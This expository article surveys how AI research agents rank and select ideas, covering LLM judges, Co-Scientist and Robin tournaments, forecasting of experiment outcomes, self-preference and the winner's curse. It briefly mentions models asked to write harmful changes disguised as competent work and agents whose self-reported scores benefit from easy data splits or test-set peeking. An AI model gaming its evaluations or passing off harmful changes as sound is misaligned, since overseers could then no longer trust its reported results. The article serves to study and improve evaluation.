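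Some systems leave the final pick to an LLM judge even after measuring how the candidates perform. ScientistTwo tests its ideas on several datasets with several metrics, so two ideas may each win on some of them. A "Selector Agent" looks through the experimental records and picks one. A formula with fixed weights could also make the choice, but someone would have to set the weights before knowing which trade-offs would come up. The judge can weigh the trade-offs in each case, but its decision is harder to predict or check.

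### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is probably the best-known system built around a tournament. Nature Asia announced its publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, together with that of Robin, a drug-discovery system from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse. A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor program divides the work among six agents, all of them built on Google's Gemini models:

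- The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent reviews them, checks their claims against published work and discards those with clear flaws.
- The Ranking agent runs the tournament.
- The Proximity agent works out which hypotheses resemble each other.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies and extends the leading hypotheses.
- The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and in the wins and losses, and passes them to the other agents as feedback.

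Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The Ranking agent tends to pair similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and top-ranked ones. The model compares lower-ranked pairs in a single step. For top-ranked pairs, it writes a debate in which simulated experts discuss the novelty, correctness and testability of both hypotheses over several turns and then reach a verdict. The winner takes Elo points from the loser. A debate gives the model more chances to notice a flaw, but it does not add independent opinions, because one model plays all the experts.

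The Evolution agent adds its new versions of hypotheses to the competition alongside the originals, so a bad revision cannot remove a good hypothesis. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the whole process an "idea tournament", which keeps ranking hypotheses as new knowledge comes in.

All of this depends on higher-rated answers being better. In early 2025, when Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, its developers tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They gave the system each question as a research goal, let it produce and rank answers, and calculated the share of correct answers within each range of Elo ratings. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4 per cent of the questions.

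The result shows that the tournament can sort right answers from wrong ones when the question has a known answer, though it still put a wrong answer first for about one exam question in five. Careful reasoning can often expose the mistake in a wrong exam answer, but a new hypothesis about a disease can be well argued, fit every published paper and still be false, which only an experiment would reveal. The test also leaves out novelty and importance, which matter a good deal in choosing a research project.

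The developers also tracked ratings across 203 research goals and found that the best hypotheses' ratings rose the longer the system worked. This is weaker evidence of progress, because top ratings can rise even if the hypotheses don't improve. Each new hypothesis enters the tournament with 1200 points, and a poor one loses some of them to the hypotheses that beat it.

Co-Scientist's ranking did well in one case outside an exam. In 2024, the microbiologist José Penadés gave it a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving, before the team had published its answer. According to Google DeepMind, the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the first matched the team's own. A single success is not enough to tell how often the top hypothesis is right.

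### Robin's ranking of drugs

Robin's tournament is simpler and has no debates. In the version described in *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini proposes drugs for a disease, and a literature-search agent writes a report on each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compares the drugs in pairs on their scientific rationale, their pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies. With 25 candidates or fewer, it compares every pair. For dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed 30 drugs, so Claude compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random. A Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking, and the researchers tested the top five drugs in the laboratory.

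The team checked the judge against human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88 per cent of the time, and the experts repeated theirs 61 per cent of the time.

A judge that always picked the longer report would score 100 per cent for consistency, so a high score doesn't show that the judge is accurate. The agreement with experts is more informative, but some of it came from the judge's instructions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from experts' comparisons. The experts were also an unreliable standard if they often reversed their own choices. Neither figure shows whether the top-ranked drugs work better than the bottom-ranked ones.

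*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) lists several other systems, in biology and materials science, in which language models both propose and judge the candidates.

### A tournament always has a winner

Xiong and colleagues ranked the ideas from their system EvoSci by having the judge compare them in pairs over five rounds. The prompt stated that a top AI conference had accepted one idea in each pair and rejected the other. The judge had to pick one even if both deserved rejection, and the winner got a point.

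The rating formulas have the same limitation. Adding 5 to every strength in a Bradley–Terry model leaves every difference βᵢ − βⱼ unchanged, and therefore every predicted result too. Suppose that a judge of the letter-sorter's changes is so well informed that each extra correct letter is worth exactly 15 Elo points. Two quite different batches of three changes would then get the same ratings:

| Place | Correct letters, first batch | Correct letters, second batch | Elo rating in either batch |
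|---|---|---|---|
| First | 446 | 424 | 1280 |
| Second | 439 | 417 | 1175 |
| Third | 437 | 415 | 1145 |

The company's existing program sorts 430 letters correctly. Every change in the first batch improves it and every change in the second makes it worse, but someone who saw only the ratings could not tell the batches apart.

Bradley–Terry strengths measure candidates only relative to each other, which can be easy to miss when the scale changes. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* converts them to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 90 could fall if stronger competitors joined, even though it looks like an exam mark. Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't show whether the candidates are good, because two equally bad candidates also tie.

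Including a candidate of known quality does help. If the existing letter-sorter competes against the second batch, it finishes first and the company knows to keep it. Co-Scientist's developers similarly compared the system's hypotheses with experts' best guesses on 15 research goals. Given enough computing time, the system's hypotheses reached higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses. But the ratings came from the system's own judge, which might give higher ratings to the system's style of writing.

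### Allowing the answer "none of these"

Another remedy is to let the agent recommend nothing. In ScientistTwo, a critic agent compares each idea's results with those of the published method and labels the idea Good, Bad or Engineer. An Engineer idea shows promise but needs adjustment, and it counts as Bad if it still isn't Good after the allowed number of adjustments. The system learns from the successes and failures, proposes new ideas and tries some it had left untested. If it reaches the last round without a Good idea, it stops without writing a paper.

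Nam and colleagues tested the system on 107 problems from published papers, and it improved on the human method in 86 of them. Always recommending the top-ranked idea would have produced 107 recommendations, at least 21 of them no better than the human method.

The more candidates an agent tries, the more likely it is that at least one will pass a minimum standard by luck. If a worthless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of sixteen independent ones passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. The agent therefore needs a stricter standard when it tries more candidates, or a second test on fresh data for the one it chooses. The Agentic Scientist can run such a test as an optional final evaluation after its search. When it drafts a task itself, it checks that the search and the final evaluation use different data.

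How strict the standard should be depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that, compared with keeping the old program, adopting a good candidate gains an amount G and adopting a bad one loses an amount L. If p is the probability that the candidate is good, adopting it pays on average only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

If a bad letter-sorter would cost the company three times what a good one would save, the company should want the probability p that the letter-sorter is good to be above 75 per cent. An Elo rating cannot give that probability, because it only measures how a candidate compares with its rivals.

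A language model can state a probability when asked, but the number is useful only if about three-quarters of the candidates given a 75 per cent chance turn out to be good. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, wants agents to recognise and admit when they do not know something. Natarajan's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures and reports its confidence in each part of a prediction. Google DeepMind says doing the same for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem.

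## Can a model tell which ideas will work before trying them?

An agent that has sixteen ideas and time to run four must predict which four are most worth running. It needs the same ability if it is to give a useful probability that an idea will succeed. In October 2026, the best models could usually predict whether a small machine-learning change would help or harm, but they were much less accurate about the size of the effect. Models tested earlier in the year were also too willing to approve weak research plans.

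### When judging is easier than producing

One reason to rely on a model's judgement is that recognising a good answer is often easier than coming up with one. Researchers call the difference between a model's accuracy at these two tasks the generation-verification gap. A model that verifies better than it generates can improve on its first answer by generating several and choosing the one it judges best, a method called best of N.

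Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap:

- **Computational.** Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together.
- **Factual.** A model may fail to recall a name but recognise it when a question contains it. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts, such as cures for made-up diseases, to eight small open models. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.
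- **Aesthetic.** Many people who could never write like Shakespeare can tell that the writing is good. Models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own, but no objective measure can confirm that they are right.

A model can be better at verifying answers than at generating them and still verify poorly. When the team replaced an invented fact with a new version and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer when asked for one but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model with this fault could approve an idea that relies on an overturned result.

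Judging an untried research idea is mostly forecasting. A judge can check that 17 × 23 is 391 using only the numbers and the rules of arithmetic. A proposal to average two classifiers can be clear, sensible and well argued, yet fail because both classifiers make the same mistakes on this company's letters. Nobody knows whether they do until someone runs the experiment. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but the reverse may be true for research ideas, since a model can write a plausible proposal in seconds while experts struggle to predict its result.

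Some flaws in a plan are visible before it is tried, such as testing a classifier on the same letters it was trained on. A judge can therefore be good at finding flaws in a plan but poor at predicting its outcome.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

Two experiments at Stanford showed that such forecasts are hard for people as well as models. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing with ideas from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet generator described earlier. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which ideas came from people. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were not clearly different,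 at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

The generator chose its best ideas by pairwise ranking, so the team also tested the ranker. Given two conference papers rewritten as proposals, one accepted and one rejected, the ranker picked the accepted one 71.4 per cent of the time. It did much worse at separating untried ideas that reviewers had placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter, agreeing with the reviewers 53.3 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. All the models' percentages in this test are consistent with a set of about 60 ideas. If that was the size, the ranker matched the reviewers on only two more ideas than expected by chance.

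The reviewers hardly agreed with each other either. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time on the same kind of test. This makes the reviewers a poor standard for judging the ranker, since a model that predicted every result correctly could still disagree with them. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with those for feasibility (0.10).

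To test which ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly chosen idea from the earlier study. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

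| Average score (1–10) | Before execution | After execution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and finished below the human ones. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the difference in how far each group fell is too large for that to be likely.

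Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see disappointing results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI proposals included expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring in six cases. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusion.

Scores before execution barely predicted scores afterwards, which is the more important result for choosing between ideas. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers found more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores after execution. These estimates are imprecise because the samples were small and the reviewers inconsistent, but a strong relationship is unlikely.

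The results for AI ideas are out of date, but the finding about expert reviewers is less dated, because people have changed more slowly than the models.

### Models as a first filter

An agent could use a judge only to reject visibly flawed plans before using computing time on them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in this role in *SoundnessBench*. They had a model extract the hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results, from papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. They labelled 641 plans sound and 458 weak, based on the soundness scores reviewers had given the papers.

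With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0 per cent of the weak plans. When the team told them to reject every plan that was not clearly strong, approval of weak plans fell to 19.9 per cent, but approval of sound plans also fell, from 91.8 to 36.2 per cent.

The last column below applies these rates to a hypothetical agent with 20 sound plans in every 100. Without a filter, 20 per cent of the plans it ran would be sound.

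| Judge and prompt | Weak plans approved | Sound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% | 24% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 35.4% | 74.6% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | None approved |

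On average, the strict prompt made the models reject more plans, both sound and weak, without making them better at telling the two apart. The approval rates for sound and weak plans were 18 percentage points apart with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one. The effect varied widely between models. The strict prompt made Opus 4.6 a better filter and GPT-5.4 a useless one. Anyone using such a filter should first test the exact model and prompt on plans of known quality.

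The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that nobody could have found in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the plans that these researchers considered unsound.

Models catch gross errors. When the team gave 100 sound plans experiments that did not fit their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. The flaws the models tend to miss are therefore subtler ones. Newer models have since overtaken all twelve and may do better.

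### Comparing ratings with later research

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether a model's ratings of ideas predict which ones resemble later successful research. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas, half after reading papers published before June 2023 and half from only a topic name, and Qwen3-32B rated them. Jiang searched 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 for close matches to each idea. Each idea's score came from its most successful match, weighted 60 per cent on citations and 40 per cent on whether a leading conference had published the match. Ideas without a match scored zero.

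The judge rated the two groups almost the same overall, with 7.44 for the ideas based on papers and 7.40 for the others, but their scores from later research were far apart, at 0.297 and 0.119. Among the ideas based on papers, those that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation for the other group was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

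Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For example, one proposal for a game-theoretic framework received 8 out of 10 but matched no later paper. However, the scoring method produces some of the negative correlation by itself, because it gives zero to any idea that resembles no later paper, including ideas that are ahead of their time.

Another problem is that Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have read some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. This judge's overall ratings had no clear relation to later success in either group. The study is therefore better evidence that those ratings were uninformative than that novelty is a bad sign.

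Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each consisting of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no experimental evidence for preferring them.

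### Forecasting measured results

A clearer test is to have a model predict experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 picked the winner in about 52 per cent of the pairs. After further training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching older papers, it picked the winner in 77 per cent.

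The original model's score of 52 per cent is hard to compare with a coin toss, though Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Two independent random guesses would pass that test 25 per cent of the time.

A trained model might succeed just by learning that a paper's new method usually beats the older ones. The team checked for this and found that its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on its predictions.

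The team also gave 45 of the pairs to human specialists, with five judging each pair. Their majority vote was right for 48.9 per cent of the pairs, compared with 64.4 per cent for the trained system, a difference of seven pairs. The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The system's accuracy was 63.6 per cent on 35 unpublished projects, well below its 77 per cent on published work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of training to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards.

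A model can pick the better of two ideas without knowing how much better it is. Bansal and colleagues also asked for the size of the effect. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and carried out 288 changes to existing solutions for eight data-science competitions, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. To get failures as well as successes, the researchers asked for half of the changes to make the score worse while still looking like something a competent researcher might try. They excluded 19 changes because of failed runs or unusable predictions, which left 269.

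Five models then predicted the new score for each idea from the task, the existing code and its score, the proposed idea and the edited code. To combine tasks with different metrics, the researchers expressed every predicted and actual change in standard deviations of the results on that task. They summarised each model's forecasts with R², which is 0 when forecasts have no linear relation to results and 1 when the relation is perfectly linear.

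| Forecaster | R² | Direction predicted correctly | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's forecasts reached an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed restraining the classifier more strongly and expected this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also forecast a large drop, but the change improved the score by one standard deviation.

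More reasoning helped the strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, while the two weakest models gained little.

The experiment may make forecasting look easier than it is in a real search. It included deliberately harmful changes, which spread the results out, whereas an agent normally chooses between ideas it expects to help. The tasks were also small, with runs limited to 15 minutes. But the researchers ran each idea only once, so some of the forecasters' apparent errors may be due to noise in the results.

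### Why the models underestimated large effects

All five models underestimated the largest changes in score. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would make predictions less extreme than the results, because nobody with incomplete information can tell in advance which ideas will have extreme results. The gap is therefore not a reason for an agent to scale up the model's forecasts.

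An agent has to work in the other direction, from a forecast to the likely result. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the forecast from the result, and for Opus 5.5 its slope was 0.61. Dividing R² by this number gives the slope of the line that predicts the result from the forecast:

0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8

When Opus 5.5 forecasts a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averages about 0.8 standard deviations. By this measure, its forecasts of large gains are slightly too high, although it underestimates the large gains that actually occur.

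### What an R² of 0.49 is worth

The last column of the table above estimates how much of the best idea's advantage an agent would get by running only the idea with the highest forecast. The estimate assumes that forecasts and results both follow bell curves and are linearly related. Their correlation is then r = √R², which for Opus 5.5 is √0.49, or 0.7.

If an idea's forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, its result will on average be r × z standard deviations above the average result. In a batch of N ideas, the highest forecast and the best result are each, on average, the same number of standard deviations, m, above their own averages. An agent that picks the idea with the highest forecast therefore gains r × m on average, while one with perfect foresight would gain m. The first agent gets a share r of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, or 70 per cent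 with Opus 5.5.

For sixteen ideas, m is about 1.77. If the effects of changes to the letter-sorter have a standard deviation of five letters, the best of sixteen would be about 8.8 letters better than the average change. Opus 5.5's top-ranked change would be about 6.2 letters better than average, and Kimi K3's about 3.2.

These gains are relative to the average idea, not to the company's existing program. Suppose the average change makes the program worse by four letters. The best change then gains 4.8 letters over the existing program, and Opus 5.5's choice gains 2.2, less than half that. Kimi K3's choice loses 0.8, so the company would do better to change nothing.

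The bell-curve assumption is also only approximate, because most of the changes in the experiment had small effects and a few had large ones. If one exceptional idea accounts for most of the possible gain, an agent that misses it loses more than the formula predicts. The agent can reduce that risk by testing several ideas with high forecasts and comparing the measured results, as Bansal and colleagues suggest.

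### Whether models favour their own ideas

When the same model proposes ideas and judges them, it may favour its own, a bias known as self-preference. To test for this, Bansal and colleagues measured how far a model's forecast for each idea lay above what its own fitted line predicted, and compared that gap with the other four models' gaps. The comparison controls for the idea's quality, because all five models forecast the same result, and the fitted lines control for each model's general optimism. Only three of the five models had written any ideas, and on average they were more optimistic about their own by just 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.08.

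*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) and *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) did find self-preference: models rated their own outputs higher. That alone does not prove bias, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better.

Two later papers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), tried to separate these explanations. According to Bansal and colleagues, part of a model's preference for its own answers disappears after controlling for the quality of the answers and of the judge. The judge's quality matters because a model that cannot spot a certain mistake will miss it in any answer, including its own.

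The results are compatible, because part of the preference remained after those controls and the tasks were different. A judge rating finished text can reward a familiar style, whereas a forecaster must predict a number that a program will later measure. The October experiment is therefore good evidence that these three models did not exaggerate the effects of their own ideas on small machine-learning tasks, but weaker evidence about how a judge rates the novelty or interest of its own proposals.

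### How consistent people are

Human judges, the obvious alternative to a model, also have unstable opinions of untried ideas. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in their own fields from 0 to 10. Typically about three weeks later, the researchers rated a second set of seven, not knowing that it included one idea they had already rated.

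The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. Individual ratings moved much more, in both directions. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. The "drift" in the title is therefore mostly inconsistency in individual ratings. There was no detectable change in how much importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

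This inconsistency can make an AI judge appear to improve. Between the two rounds, the team adjusted a model judge to match the first round of human ratings and used it to select new AI ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the repeated idea's score rose by more than that even though the idea was unchanged. When the team corrected for this rise, the improvement disappeared.

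People may still be better than models at knowing when they can predict a result. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues asked 15 models and a group of human specialists to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the 405 questions required a number or a written answer, so a guess would seldom be right. The models were right between 14 and 26 per cent of the time, and the specialists about 20 per cent.

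The specialists were right about 80 per cent of the time when they considered a result predictable without an experiment, and about 5 per cent of the time when they did not. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were right only about 20 per cent of the time even when they reported very high confidence. Newer models may have improved, but a laboratory could not have used these models' confidence to tell which predictions were reliable enough to skip an experiment.

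## Why does the chosen candidate usually look better than it is?

An agent that cannot predict which ideas will work has to test them and compare the scores. The best score tends to overstate how good that candidate is, even if the agent measured every candidate honestly, because picking the highest score favors candidates that got lucky in the test. This effect is called the winner's curse, and its size depends on how much the candidates really differ and how noisy the test is. A separate problem is that the score can stop tracking what people want, which more testing of the same kind does not fix.

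### How much of the winner's lead is luck

A candidate's measured score is its true score, meaning what it would get on an unlimited number of test items, plus some noise. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of s, and the noise averages zero, has a standard deviation of e and is unrelated to the true scores. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the measured scores have a variance of s² + e², of which only s² reflects real differences. If both quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average candidate is

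expected true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

This holds for every candidate, including the winner. The rest of the winner's measured lead is luck.

The best of sixteen measured scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If s is 1 percentage point and e is 3 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 points. The winner then appears to be 5.6 points above average, but only a tenth of that lead, about 0.6 points, is real. If e is 1 point, the winner appears to be 2.5 points above average and is really 1.25 points above.

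A perfect test would have found a candidate 1.8 points above average, so the noisier test also led to a worse choice. Trying more candidates still improves the choice, but slowly. With a hundred candidates and 3 points of noise, the winner appears 7.9 points above average but is really 0.8 above. Researchers at Anthropic acknowledge that their agents' best method was the one with the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

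A noisy experiment can be a worse guide than a good forecast. If s is the spread of the true scores and e is the spread of the noise, the correlation between measured and true scores is the square root of s²/(s² + e²). This is 0.71 when the noise equals the true spread, which is about as good as Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of small machine-learning experiments. When the noise is three times the true spread, the correlation drops to 0.32, slightly below that of Kimi K3, the weakest forecaster in the same comparison.

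The formula is much older than AI agents. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) identifies it as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in business decisions, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. If three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

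The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly best, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) fixed an error in their simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. When they are 3 apart, it is 0.07.

### How many test items it takes

When an evaluator marks each test item right or wrong, an item helps to separate two candidates only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Suppose any two candidates differ in this way on 18 per cent of the items. With n items, the difference between their scores has a variance of about 0.18/n. Each candidate contributes half, so

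e = √(0.09 / n)

The table applies this to sixteen candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Test items | Noise e (points) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 900 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.69 |

Cutting the noise to a third takes nine times as many items. Extra items also don't reduce noise from other sources, such as a training run that gives different results when repeated.

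### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In October 2026, Hu and Tang tested these ideas on language models that tried to improve their own instructions. Each run began with one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four rewrites. A program scored the rewrites on a small selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

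The first rewrite often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. When 16 items were used to choose among rewrites, the best-scoring rewrite's real lead over the average one was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead. The bell-curve formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points across nine settings and a range of test sizes. It was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, because a bell curve does not allow for such extreme results.

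Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses before starting new runs, eight of each kind. Only the first of the hypotheses below held up well.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger selection set makes the final score more honest | The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 with 256. The reduction was clear in three settings and fell just short of significance in the fourth. |
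| A larger selection set leads to larger real gains | True for both models on TREC, by 10.5 and 6.4 points. There was no clear difference on GSM8K. |
| With 16 items, the loop makes Banking77 accuracy worse | Not confirmed. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on average, and four of eight runs lost ground. |
| A threshold based on pilot runs beats keeping anything that scores higher | Not confirmed. It ended 2.1 points lower, which could be due to chance. |
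| Confirming the winner on the other half of the selection set beats keeping anything that scores higher | Not confirmed. It ended 1.6 points lower, which could also be due to chance. |

The failure of the stricter rules is surprising because, in theory, they should do better when most proposals are harmful. If the average rewrite has a true effect of μ, the expected effect of the best-scoring rewrite is positive only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where e is the size of the measurement noise and s is the spread of true effects. For example, if the average rewrite lowers the score by 5 points and the noise equals the true spread, a rewrite is worth keeping only if its measured gain is more than 5 points.

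That calculation assumes fresh test items in every round, but these loops reused the same ones, so each new rewrite had to beat a score that luck had inflated. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and suggest it may act as a hidden threshold, although their experiments don't isolate its effect. Strict rules also reject real improvements. On TREC, using a standard significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gains.

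The overstatement persisted with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When loops with 16 items started from an already good instruction, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

A candidate can still be a good choice when its score is misleading. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a program that evolves instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. Yet GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 items. Each candidate needed fewer evaluations with the small set, so GEPA could try far more candidates, which seems to have made up for the noise. All these experiments tested instructions for fairly small models, so the effects may be larger or smaller for agents that write code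 or run research.

### When the overstatement is small

Choosing on noisy scores can exaggerate a candidate's quality a lot, though it does not always do so. In *Winning by Peeking* (August 2026), Zhang and Zhao examined a mistake in Orcetra, their own automated machine learning tool. For each dataset, Orcetra tried many models, scored each one on the test data and reported the best score. Its two rivals used the test data only once. Orcetra appeared to win on 57 per cent of 513 datasets. When Zhang and Zhao corrected the mistake and repeated the comparison on 143 of them, Orcetra's share of wins on those datasets fell from 59 to 34 per cent.

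The winner's curse explains only a small part of that fall. Zhang and Zhao compared the best test score with the test score of the model that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the score by an average of 0.11 accuracy points with two candidates, 0.13 with ten and 0.27 with eighty. This accounted for about 5 percentage points of the fall in win rate. Most of the rest came from unequal computing time, because Orcetra had typically run for twice its 60-second limit.

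A common rule of thumb, which multiplies the standard error of one model's score by √(2 ln K) for K candidates, would have predicted a gain of up to 1.30 points. This overstates how much luck can help the winner because all the candidates were scored on the same test data. An unusually easy set of rows raises every score together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. The rule also estimates the winner's lead over an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao measured its lead over one that was already well chosen.

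Even a small bias can change the winner when scores are close. Orcetra's median lead over the better of its rivals was only 0.10 points on the classification datasets.

Inconsistent test data may explain why some research agents seemed to get worse the longer they searched. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 data-science competitions. Agents usually split the data themselves and report their own scores, so a candidate can win because its split was easy. The team instead used the same split for every candidate, hid the answers and did the scoring outside the agent's control. Performance then kept improving for 72 hours, by which point agents placed 18.4 percentile points higher on the competitions' leaderboards than they did under the usual setup.

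Choosing the final candidate on data not used in the search made little difference, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noisy evaluation rather than to agents memorising the data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) asks why agents that repeatedly query the same validation set don't overfit to it more.

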